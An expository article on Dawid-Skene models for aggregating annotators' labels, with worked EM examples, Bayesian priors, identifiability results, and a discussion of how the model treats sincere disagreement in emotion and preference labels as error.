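# Dawid-Skene annotator models applied to emotion and preference labels

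## Annotators, labels and the reasons they differ

A Dawid-Skene model is a statistical method for estimating the correct category of something from the reports of several fallible people. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed it in 1979 to find a consensus among patient histories taken by different doctors. Machine learning researchers now use it, and many models derived from it, on labels for text, images and sound. The people or programs that assign the labels are *annotators*, and each thing they label is an *item*. The model assumes that every item has one correct category, its *true label*, which nobody observes directly. It estimates that label from the annotators' responses alone, along with how often each annotator errs and which wrong labels they tend to choose.

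*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes 267,905 short clips of podcast speech. At least five annotators listened to each clip, and each picked one emotion from a list. The clip is labelled with the emotion that most annotators chose, so one with three votes for anger and two for neutral is labelled anger. A clip with two votes for anger, two for neutral and one for sadness is labelled "no agreement", as are 48,180 clips (18% of the collection) in total. Later studies tend to leave these clips out. For example, *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), a study of emotion in English and Taiwanese Mandarin speech, uses an earlier release of the corpus and excludes them.

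### Several annotators and one vote

Single annotations are cheap but not very trustworthy, which is the main reason for buying several. *Cheap and Fast* (2008) was an early test of this idea. It collected labels from non-experts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, for five language tasks, including emotion recognition. The non-experts' labels agreed closely with experts' labels on all five.

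The usual way to combine the labels is majority vote: the label with the most votes wins. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when this is a good idea. Suppose there are two possible labels, each of five annotators picks the true one with probability *p*, and their mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The majority is then right with probability

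10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵

where the terms stand for exactly three, four and five correct votes. Annotators who are right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 84% of the time. If they are right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes bad annotators worse.

Purificato and colleagues also prove that no rule can beat majority vote when the annotators are equally accurate, better than chance, and err equally often on both labels, provided their error rate is lower than the *prevalence* of the rarer label. A label's prevalence is the share of items for which it is the true label. When a label is rare enough, a narrow majority for it is more likely to be wrong than right.

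### From votes to probabilities

The majority label can be less probable than the alternative. Suppose three of five annotators label a podcast clip angry and two label it neutral. Suppose also that 10% of clips are truly angry and 90% neutral, and that every annotator mislabels 20% of the clips of either sort. The *prior* is the probability of a label before anyone has voted, here 0.1 for anger. The *likelihood* is the probability of the votes if a given label is true. If the clip is angry, three annotators were right and two wrong, which has probability 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.020. If it is neutral, three were wrong and two right, which has probability 0.2³ × 0.8², or about 0.005. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior and rescaling the two products to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each label after the votes. For anger it is 0.31. The votes are four times as probable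 if the clip is angry, but neutral clips are nine times as common, so neutral is still the better guess.

The true label in this calculation is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that no one measures. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities together assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's response gives no further information about another's.

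A minority can also win because it is more accurate. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose one category and the third, the most accurate of them, chooses the other. The category with two votes has a prior of 0.2 and a posterior of 0.11, so the two-to-one vote in its favour made it less probable. The calculation requires an *error matrix* for each annotator, a table of how often that person gives each response for each true label.

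The benefit of weighting annotators this way depends on how much they differ in quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports simulations in which six judges chose between two labels for each item. When all six were strong and similar, majority vote came close to the best achievable result. Learned weights improved results substantially only when the judges differed in quality.

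### What agreement coefficients measure

Few annotation projects know their annotators' error rates. What they usually report is how often the annotators agree, with a correction for luck. The correction matters because two people who each marked 95% of clips neutral without listening would still agree on about nine clips in ten. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula for the best known of them, Cohen's kappa:

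κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreements, can also be used with missing labels and numerical scales. Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.411 for the choice among eight emotions and consider this high for natural speech. Researchers have used words such as "fair" and "substantial" to describe ranges of kappa, but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

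Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on the annotators. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 82% of items. Their kappa is 0.64 if the two possible labels are equally common but 0.25 if one label covers 95% of items, even though their accuracy is the same. Passonneau and Carpenter get a figure slightly below zero for the 95% case because they use the 90% accuracy as the rate of agreement, but their point still holds. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the same warning about AI models that judge the safety of other models' answers, where nearly every verdict on some questions is "no".

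The podcast corpus may show the effect too. Kappa is 0.294 in a test set where 46% of clips are neutral, and 0.510 in one with equal numbers of each emotion. Busso and colleagues attribute the low figure to the uncertainty of neutral speech. That is plausible, but kappa's correction for chance agreement also lowers the figure when one label is so common. The balanced set also excludes clips marked "no agreement", which must raise its kappa.

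Annotators can agree and all be wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong one of two answers agree perfectly. Real annotators can also agree on wrong answers by misreading an instruction in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) therefore separates two questions that are easily confused when agreement is high: whether a measurement would come out the same if repeated, and whether it captures the intended concept. Agreement bears on the first question but does not settle the second. A low coefficient does not show which annotator is at fault, or whether any of them is.

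### Four reasons for two annotators to differ

The simplest reason annotators differ is carelessness. The extreme case is *spamming*, or answering without regard to the item. In 2021 Busso and colleagues suspected bots when their online tasks disappeared as soon as they posted them and some batches came back with every clip marked "happy". They eventually removed 430 online workers and 44,968 annotations, and had student annotators redo the clips. They removed workers for low agreement with others, a criterion that catches bots but would also exclude attentive listeners who perceive emotion in voices differently from most people.

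Annotators who are trying to label well still make mistakes. The annotation researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed blamed tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords. Annotators would normally correct these mistakes on a second look. Such mistakes may be common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators responded inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that could be wavering over hard items rather than error.

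Annotators sometimes disagree because the item lacks information they need to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a slur reclaimed by the group it targets. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the text may not reveal that. The item is ambiguous, so more careful annotators would not help. The paper contrasts this with disagreement caused by a gap in the instructions. In "Berlin decided …", an annotator can mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the instructions include a rule for cities that stand for governments.

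The remaining reason is a sincere difference in feeling or value. One prompt in a set of AI conversations asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other states that physical discipline is not acceptable. Two annotators can read both carefully, understand the instructions, and still choose differently because they disagree about how to treat animals. A better rule could make their answers match only by deciding the matter for them.

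A single disagreement can have more than one of these causes, and the labels alone don't show which. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed their differences and sorted them into errors, subjective differences, and cases where both answers were correct. Before this review, they had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and the cases where both answers were correct set aside, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from errors or compatible answers, though the annotators may have been reluctant to classify their own answers as errors.

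Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated all low-agreement annotations as errors and refused to pay many annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from the task or the items.

### Affective ratings and preference labels

Sincere differences matter most when the label concerns a feeling or a preference. An *affective rating* records the emotion that an annotator perceives in an item or feels in response to it, and the two are easy to confuse. The rating can be a category, such as anger or sadness, or a position on a scale, usually *valence* (negative to positive) or *arousal* (calm to active). Busso and colleagues collect both valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7 and average the ratings across annotators to get each clip's value. Two clips labeled as anger can differ widely in arousal if the anger is cold in one and shouted in the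 other.

A *preference label* records which of two AI responses to the same prompt an annotator considers better. Developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, and then train the AI system to earn high scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that developers commonly reduce several annotators' preferences to a majority vote before training the reward model. They examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators per pair of responses. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after they set aside the pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

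They then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether they preferred the 356-word response or the 53-word one. Length, style or an underspecified prompt was a factor in more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Sorting the disagreements by reason also required judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed with one another at a kappa of just under 0.6.

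A second group of annotators does not reliably reproduce the first group's choices either. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators judged pairs of responses from an existing preference dataset and matched the original labels 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

The idea of a true label is easier to defend when annotators are asked what a speaker felt than when they are asked which answer they prefer. There is arguably a fact about what the speaker felt, and a listener can miss it, but it is hard to see how a careful, honest annotator could be wrong about their own preference. Harvey and colleagues remark that agreement is not necessarily a meaningful measure for such tasks.

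### From removing disagreement to modelling it

For about a decade, research on language has been moving away from the assumption that each item has one correct label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, traces the main steps. Aroyo and Welty argued that annotators often disagree because the items are ambiguous, rather than because the annotators make errors. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If the disagreement had been only random noise around one answer, more ratings should have averaged it out.

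Plank (2022) introduced the current term, *human label variation*, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. It means plausible variation in annotation, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a difference of view, or several correct answers. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention.

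Plank sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation, by combining labels or discarding contested items, and those that embrace it, by training on the separate labels or on the share of annotators who chose each one. Dawid-Skene models belong to the first group because, as Xu and Jurgens put it, they treat disagreement as noise around a single hidden label. Methods that embrace variation still have to deal with errors, since a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the bots' labels. Plank calls separating errors from signal an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked.

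When annotators disagree about a single item, their votes do not establish whether any of them is wrong. Suppose three of the five annotators label the podcast clip angry and two label it neutral. If the clip is truly angry and each annotator has a 60% chance of hearing it correctly, the probability of these responses is 0.6³ × 0.4². The probability is the same if there is no correct answer and the five are drawn at random from a population in which 60% sincerely hear anger and 40% sincerely hear nothing in particular. The votes therefore give no reason to prefer either account. A Dawid-Skene model assumes from the start that an item's true label is the same for every annotator. Under this *shared-truth assumption*, the three who chose anger and the two who chose neutral cannot all be right.

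## The Dawid-Skene model and how it is fitted

Two doctors who take the same patient's history can record different answers to the same question. If we knew the right answers, we could calculate each doctor's error rate by counting their mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates without knowing the right answers.

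Dawid and Skene illustrated the method with anaesthetists' assessments of patients before surgery. According to CRAN's *Package {rater}*, the manual for a program that includes these data, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist went through all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others went through them once, so each patient has seven ratings, for a total of 315. The model uses these ratings to estimate which category each patient belongs to, what share of patients belongs to each category, and how often each anaesthetist gives each rating to patients in each category.

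The seven ratings are unanimous for only 16 patients. Patient 2 received three 3s from the first anaesthetist and 4, 3, 3 and 4 from the others, so a majority vote gives category 3. Patient 12 received three 2s from the first anaesthetist and 3, 3, 4 and 3 from the others, so categories 2 and 3 tie. Both patients are also hard to classify with the model.

### Prevalence, error matrices and the likelihood

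The model assumes the ratings are generated in two random steps. First, each item gets a true label, which is *k* with probability π*ₖ*, the prevalence of *k*. Then each annotator *j* rates the item, responding *l* with probability θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) when the true label is *k*. These probabilities form the annotator's own error matrix, in which each row covers one true label and sums to 1. A perfect annotator's matrix has 1s on the diagonal, where the response matches the true label, and 0s elsewhere.

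For all the observed responses together, given some set of prevalences and error matrices, the likelihood is

Pr(*y* | π, θ) = ∏*ᵢ* ∑*ₖ* π*ₖ* ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*)

Here *y* stands for all the responses and *yᵢⱼ* for annotator *j*'s response to item *i*. The product over *j*, on the right, is the probability of one item's responses if its true label is *k*. Multiplying across annotators assumes that their responses are independent given the true label. The sum over *k* weights each possible true label by its prevalence, because the true label is unknown. The product over *i* combines all the items. An annotator contributes one factor for each time they label an item, and none if they skip it.

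Fitting the model by *maximum likelihood* means finding the prevalences and error matrices that make the observed responses most probable. For the anaesthetists, each of the five matrices has 12 free numbers and the prevalences have three, so there are 63 numbers to estimate from only 315 ratings.

### The EM algorithm

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fits the model when both the true labels and the error matrices are unknown. It alternates between using Bayes' rule to calculate the probable true labels from the current error matrices, as in the podcast example earlier, and re-estimating the error matrices from counts weighted by those probabilities.

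1. Give each item *i* a starting probability *qᵢ*(*k*) for each possible true label *k*. The share of votes for that label is a common choice.
2. Re-estimate the prevalences and error matrices, treating these probabilities as fractions of an item. The prevalence π*ₖ* is the average of *qᵢ*(*k*) over all items. The entry θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) is the sum of *qᵢ*(*k*) over the items that *j* labelled *l*, divided by the sum of *qᵢ*(*k*) over all the items that *j* labelled.
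3. Recalculate each item's posterior with the new estimates. For each *k*, multiply π*ₖ* by θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*) for every annotator who labelled the item, then rescale the results to add up to 1. These are the new *qᵢ*(*k*).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round of EM can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". However, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes, EM finds a local maximum of the likelihood. No small change can improve that solution, but a better one may exist elsewhere, so the starting values matter. If every item starts with equal probabilities for all labels, EM never changes them, because every annotator appears to respond in the same way whatever the true label. Starting from vote shares avoids this by assuming that the majority is usually right.

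Some researchers start the fit from human-checked labels instead. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to annotate code comments and took its starting prevalences and error matrices from 400 human-labelled items. With only two annotators, the fitted estimates probably depend heavily on those human labels.

### A posterior and a re-estimation by hand

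Suppose that yes and no are equally prevalent and that three annotators, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both labels, answer yes, no and no. The first annotator's yes is nine times as probable if the true label is yes (0.9 against 0.1). Each no is two thirds as probable if the true label is yes (0.4 against 0.6). The odds in favour of yes are

9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4

so the posterior for yes is 4/5, or 0.8, and the majority loses. It would take six annotators of accuracy 0.6, all answering no, to outweigh the one yes.

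The next example shows how to estimate the annotators' accuracies, which the previous example took as given. Annotators A, B and C label four items, and each item's starting probability of yes is its share of yes votes.

| Item | A | B | C | Starting probability of yes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 |
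| 4 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so EM counts two of the four items as truly yes and estimates the prevalence of yes at 0.5. A answered yes to items 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1.67, so A's estimated probability of answering yes to a truly yes item is 1.67/2, or 0.83. B's is the same. C answered yes to items 1 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 1.33, so C's estimate is 1.33/2, or 0.67. By symmetry, each annotator has the same estimated probability of answering no to a truly no item.

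For item 2, the yes answers from A and B each multiply the odds by 5 (0.83 against 0.17), and the no from C halves them. This makes the odds 12.5 to 1 and raises the posterior from 0.67 to 0.93. A second re-estimation gives accuracies of 0.95 for A and B and 0.53 for C. If the rounds continue, A and B approach 1 and C approaches 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss, where C's answers have no effect. Nobody has checked any of the answers, so C lost influence only because A and B agreed with each other.

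### Why a matrix and not a score

A single accuracy figure cannot describe an annotator who leans towards one label. Suppose an annotator labelling clips as angry or neutral hears anger in 95% of the angry clips but also in 40% of the neutral ones. If the two labels are equally common, this annotator is right 77.5% of the time, and a model that uses only that figure gives both of their responses the same weight, odds of 3.4 to 1. A model that uses the error matrix gives more weight to "neutral", which favours neutral by 12 to 1 (0.60 against 0.05), than to "angry", which favours anger by only 2.4 to 1 (0.95 against 0.40).

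*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) gives a real example in which five dentists checked X-rays of teeth for decay. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. In the fitted model, the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth is much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. The model therefore gives little weight to a report of decay from the fifth dentist alone, and more weight to that dentist's report of a healthy tooth.

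With more than two labels, the matrix can also show which wrong label an annotator tends to choose. Passonneau and Carpenter had online workers mark which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used. According to the model, when one worker chose sense 1 of "help", the true label was often sense 6. Such responses are inaccurate but still informative, because the model can infer the likely true label from them.

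An annotator whose confusion matrix has identical rows provides no information, since each response is equally probable under every true label and cancels out of the posterior. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) examined one self-confessed spammer in an online game about how phrases refer to things. Players chose among four categories, and this one picked "newly mentioned" with an estimated probability of at least 0.92 whatever the true category. Accuracy alone can miss such players. The known spammers favoured a category so common that their median accuracy was 0.55.

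A full matrix has more numbers to estimate. Pullin and colleagues compared it, on the anaesthetists' ratings, with a simpler model that spreads each annotator's errors evenly over the wrong categories. They write that the simpler model is slightly preferred, but their figures favour the full matrix. It scores −234.0 for predicting ratings left out of the fit, against −245.7 for the simpler model, and higher is better. This result makes sense because most of the anaesthetists' errors were off by only one point on the four-point scale.

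### Zeros, ones and prior beliefs

In the four-item example, EM ends with the estimate that A and B never make a mistake. Each estimate is a plain proportion, so it is 1 for an annotator who gave the right response on two items out of two, even though two items are too few to show that anyone is infallible.

A 0 elsewhere in a matrix can do more damage, as it does for patient 2. The second anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, including patient 2. When EM starts from vote shares, patient 2 has a 0.29 probability of belonging to category 4. The first round raises it to 0.60, and later rounds raise it to 1. By then EM has put all three patients in category 4, so the second anaesthetist's estimated probability of giving a 4 to a category 3 patient is exactly 0. Multiplying by that 0 rules out category 3 for patient 2, even though five of the patient's seven ratings were 3s.

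The Bayesian version of the model prevents this by adding a *prior distribution*, a statement of which prevalences and error matrices are plausible before seeing the data. The usual choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters act roughly like counts of imaginary responses that the annotator has already given. By default, Pullin and colleagues add eight imaginary responses to each row of each error matrix, 60% of them correct, so with two labels 4.8 are correct and 3.2 are wrong. If the true labels are known, an annotator with two correct responses out of two then has an estimated accuracy of (2 + 4.8)/(2 + 8), or 0.68. With 200 out of 200, the estimate would be 0.98, because the prior matters less as the data grow.

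A much weaker prior is enough to remove the zeros. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system that examines microscope slides of tissue, adds the equivalent of one extra slide to each row, split equally among the possible answers. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, notes that under a completely flat prior the most probable estimates are the same as those from EM.

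Pullin and colleagues also replace EM, which finds a single best solution, with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This draws many sets of prevalences and error matrices, each in proportion to its probability given the ratings and the prior, and averages the patients' posteriors over them. EM calculates the posteriors as if its estimates were exactly right, which makes the posteriors overconfident. In the Bayesian refit, the four prevalences are 0.38, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.08. The last is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 0.14. The first anaesthetist rates a category 1 patient as a 1 with probability 0.86. All but five patients have a posterior close to 0 or 1 for every category.

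The Bayesian fit puts patient 2 in category 3 with probability 0.98, whereas EM used the same seven ratings and put the patient in category 4 with probability 1. Only one patient in the data received nothing but 4s, so both results depend on very little evidence about how the anaesthetists rate category 4 patients. In the Bayesian fit, the prior makes up for the missing evidence.

In the refit, the most probable category for patient 12 is 2, although every anaesthetist except the first chose 3 or 4. The model treats the first anaesthetist's three 2s as independent evidence. But a doctor who misreads a form once is quite likely to misread it the same way a few weeks later, and no prior on the error matrices corrects for that correlation.

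A prior can also express a belief that annotators are competent, which helps choose between two solutions that the responses cannot distinguish. For yes-or-no labels, exchanging yes and no in all the true labels and changing every accuracy *a* to 1 − *a* leaves the likelihood the same. In the four-item example, the responses are as probable if A and B are always wrong as if they are always right. Stan's guide suggests imaginary counts that, for two labels, amount to an average accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for Pullin and colleagues. Either prior makes the solution with competent annotators more probable than its mirror image. Paun and colleagues instead use flat priors on the error matrices and check a few items with known labels to see which solution is right. This requires some expert labelling but provides evidence of competence, whereas the other two priors assume it. If most annotators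 have misunderstood the task in the same way, those priors favour the wrong solution.

### What the model gains over majority vote

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word-sense labels for 45 English words. They took roughly 1,000 sentences for each word and had 228 online workers label the word's sense, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained students had already labelled sentences with the same words, but their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.5 for 20 of the words. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a posterior probability above 0.99. For "help", where the students' alpha was 0.26, the share was 81%.

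The model's probabilities, which a majority vote does not provide, let people who use the labels give less weight to the doubtful ones. By allowing for the workers' biases, the model also changed the estimated prevalences. It put the first sense of "add" at 0.51, well below its share of the majority votes. Hiring online workers brought the cost of each label down to $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels, but a majority vote over the same responses would have cost the same.

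None of these figures measures accuracy. The students' labels matched the workers' most common choice more often than they matched the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter still prefer the model, partly because they found no evidence that one student's label was more informative than one worker's. If it wasn't, the students' labels are a weak test of either method. The high posteriors are not strong evidence either, because they are easy to reach with many labels per item. With two equally common labels and 24 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, an 18-to-6 split gives a posterior of 0.99. That posterior is justified only if the annotators make mistakes independently, and Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that difficult sentences lead people to make the same mistakes.

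Paun and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing the model and majority vote with expert labels on four datasets. In 800 judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, the model was right on 92% and majority vote on 90%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On 5,892 phrases from the online game, the model reached 94% and majority vote 88%, so the model made half as many errors. On the two smallest datasets, of 177 and 462 items, using the model made no difference.

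One would expect the largest gain on the game data, because a few good players made most of the annotations and many much weaker players made the rest, so there was a lot to learn about whom to trust. In the 177-item dataset, every annotator was more than 95% accurate, and both methods were right on 99% of the items.

Paun and colleagues also tested whether the posteriors can be used to find doubtful items. On the three datasets where accuracy could still improve, it rose when they set aside the items whose posteriors were least concentrated on one label. The posteriors are therefore useful for choosing which items to send to an expert, although this test does not show that labels with a posterior of 0.99 are right 99% of the time.

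## Why agreement can stand in for accuracy, and when it cannot

In the four-item example, the model took agreement as a sign of accuracy. If its assumptions hold, that inference is sound. Suppose three annotators answer yes or no, and each is equally accurate on both labels. Two of them, with accuracies *a* and *b*, agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of items on which they agree is

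*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = ½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½)

If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then (*a* − ½)(*b* − ½) is 0.12, and the matching products are 0.08 for A and C and 0.06 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives (*a* − ½)² = 0.16, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of this formula to choose starting values for EM.

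### What each assumption contributes

Under the model's shared-truth assumption, an item's true label is the only thing its annotators have in common, so any agreement beyond chance must come from that label.

The formula can multiply the annotators' probabilities because it assumes conditional independence. Suppose all three annotators are right 70% of the time, but B violates this assumption by copying A's answers. A and B then agree on every item, and each agrees with C on 58% of items. The formula gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 58%, instead of 70% for all three.

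The model also assumes that an annotator's error matrix is the same for every item, which lets it estimate each row by pooling all items with the same true label. Suppose instead that three annotators are right on 95% of the easy half of the items and 55% of the hard half. They are right 75% of the time overall, but any two agree on 70.5% of items, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 82%. Annotators who struggle with the same hard items make correlated errors even if they never communicate.

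The formula gives the square of *a* − ½, so A could be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If we assume that annotators are better than chance, the answer is 90%. This assumption need not hold for every annotator. Zhang and colleagues divide the annotators into three groups and require only that, on average within each group, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.

Finally, the model fixes the possible true labels in advance. Pullin and colleagues point out that this separates it from other *latent class models*, which also sort items into hidden classes. If annotators choose between "angry" and "neutral", a Dawid-Skene model has two classes, and the angry class is the one whose items mostly receive the response "angry".

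### Counting the unknowns

If annotators can be more accurate on one label than on the other, each has two unknown accuracies, and the prevalence is one more unknown. The data are the shares of items that receive each pattern of responses. Two annotators can produce four patterns (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), but the shares add up to 1, so only three are free to vary.

| Annotators | Free proportions in the data | Unknowns in the model |
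|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Labels from two annotators are not enough to determine the model's unknowns. Even if each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as accuracies of 100% and 74%. With three annotators, there are exactly as many observed proportions as unknowns, so none are left to test the model. With four, there are six more proportions than unknowns, and these can show that the model does not fit.

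Having at least as many free proportions as unknowns is necessary to determine the unknowns, but not always sufficient. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a known case with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no responses. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free proportions, yet many sets of values for the unknowns produce the same proportions.

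A theorem by J. Kruskal gives a condition that does guarantee a unique solution for three annotators. It depends on how distinct the rows of each error matrix are. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number *I* such that any *I* of its rows are linearly independent, which means that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. With *K* possible true labels, each with some prevalence, the error matrices and prevalences are unique, apart from the names of the classes, if

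*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*K* + 2

For two labels, the three ranks must add up to 6. A two-row matrix has rank 2 if its rows differ and rank 1 if they are the same, so each of the three annotators must respond differently to the two kinds of item. One spammer among the three violates the condition. For four labels, the ranks must add up to at least 10 out of a possible 12, so the condition can still hold when an annotator cannot tell all the labels apart.

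Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more annotators by combining them into three groups and treating each group's joint response as a single response. They show that 2⌈log₂*K*⌉ + 1 annotators who answer yes or no are enough to identify *K* classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three annotators are enough for two classes, and five for four. The guarantee is *generic*, meaning that it can fail for special values of the unknowns, such as when two classes produce identical responses, but those values make up a vanishingly small part of the possibilities. It also assumes that we know the number of classes and the exact proportions of the joint responses, which would take unlimited data.

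### Label switching and where EM starts

Even a solution that is unique in this sense has several versions, because renaming the hidden classes throughout the model doesn't change the likelihood. Statisticians call this *label switching*. A solution with two classes has two versions, like the mirror-image solutions in the four-item example, and one with four classes has 24.

Maximum likelihood can find any version of the class labelling, and the researcher can then name the classes. But if a Bayesian sampler spends half its time in each version of a two-class model, every item's posterior probability averages 0.5. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) prevents this by requiring every annotator to be at least slightly more likely to answer yes when the true label is yes than when it is no. The model therefore cannot identify an annotator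 who has confused the two buttons, whose answers would be useful if reversed.

Zhang and colleagues keep EM away from poor local maxima by calculating its starting values with a *spectral method*, which uses matrix and tensor algebra to extract the error matrices from averages of the responses. They average the labels within each of three groups of annotators, measure how the averages vary together across items, and split that pattern into one component per class. They then match each component to a label by its largest entry, which assumes that the correct label is the most likely response. They prove that a single round of EM from this start nearly reaches the best possible error rate if there are enough annotators and items. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) suggests that EM is not essential for reaching the best rate.

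The choice of starting values made little difference on real data. Zhang and colleagues compared their method of choosing them with starting from majority vote on five datasets, and the error rates never differed by more than about one percentage point. Both versions beat plain majority vote on all five datasets, with error rates of about 16% against 27% on judgements of web search results. But their proof applies only to labels that follow the Dawid-Skene model.

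### Two groups that make no errors

Now suppose the annotators belong to two *opinion groups*, whose members see things alike, and that nobody makes a mistake. Each item has three annotators from the larger group and two from the smaller. The groups give different answers to a share *d* of the items, the *divisive* ones, and the same answer to the rest. If yes and no are equally common, four patterns occur:

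| Larger group's three answers | Smaller group's two answers | Share of items | Label in the two-class fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (1 − *d*)/2 | yes |
| no | no | (1 − *d*)/2 | no |
| yes | no | *d*/2 | yes |
| no | yes | *d*/2 | no |

A Dawid-Skene model has only two classes for these four patterns. If it treats the larger group's answers as true, that group's members have an accuracy of 1 and the smaller group's members have an accuracy of 1 − *d*, because they are "wrong" on every divisive item. If it treats the smaller group's answers as true, the accuracies are reversed. The first solution has two imperfect annotators per item and the second has three, so the first has the higher likelihood. When *d* is 0.5, the first solution makes each item's responses twice as probable (1/8 against 1/16), so its advantage doubles with every additional item. EM also reaches the first solution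 when it starts from vote shares.

If a fifth of the items are divisive, the model estimates that the smaller group's members are 80% accurate. If half are divisive, it estimates 50%, the same as guessing at random, and their answers have no effect on any posterior. If more than half are divisive, the model treats a yes from them as evidence for no. The posterior for the larger group's answer is 1 on every divisive item, even though the vote was three to two.

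Collecting more items strengthens this result, but changing who is recruited could reverse it. If the smaller group supplied three of the five annotators for each item, the model would treat that group's answers as the true labels, and the other group would look careless. The estimates therefore depend on who took part, even though every annotator answered every question correctly by their own standards.

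### Checking for leftover agreement

The mistake still shows in how often annotators agree. Any two members of the smaller group agree on every item. The model treats their errors as independent, so it predicts that they agree on only a share (1 − *d*)² + *d*² of items, which is 68% if *d* is 0.2 and 50% if *d* is 0.5. The model does not account for the remaining agreement.

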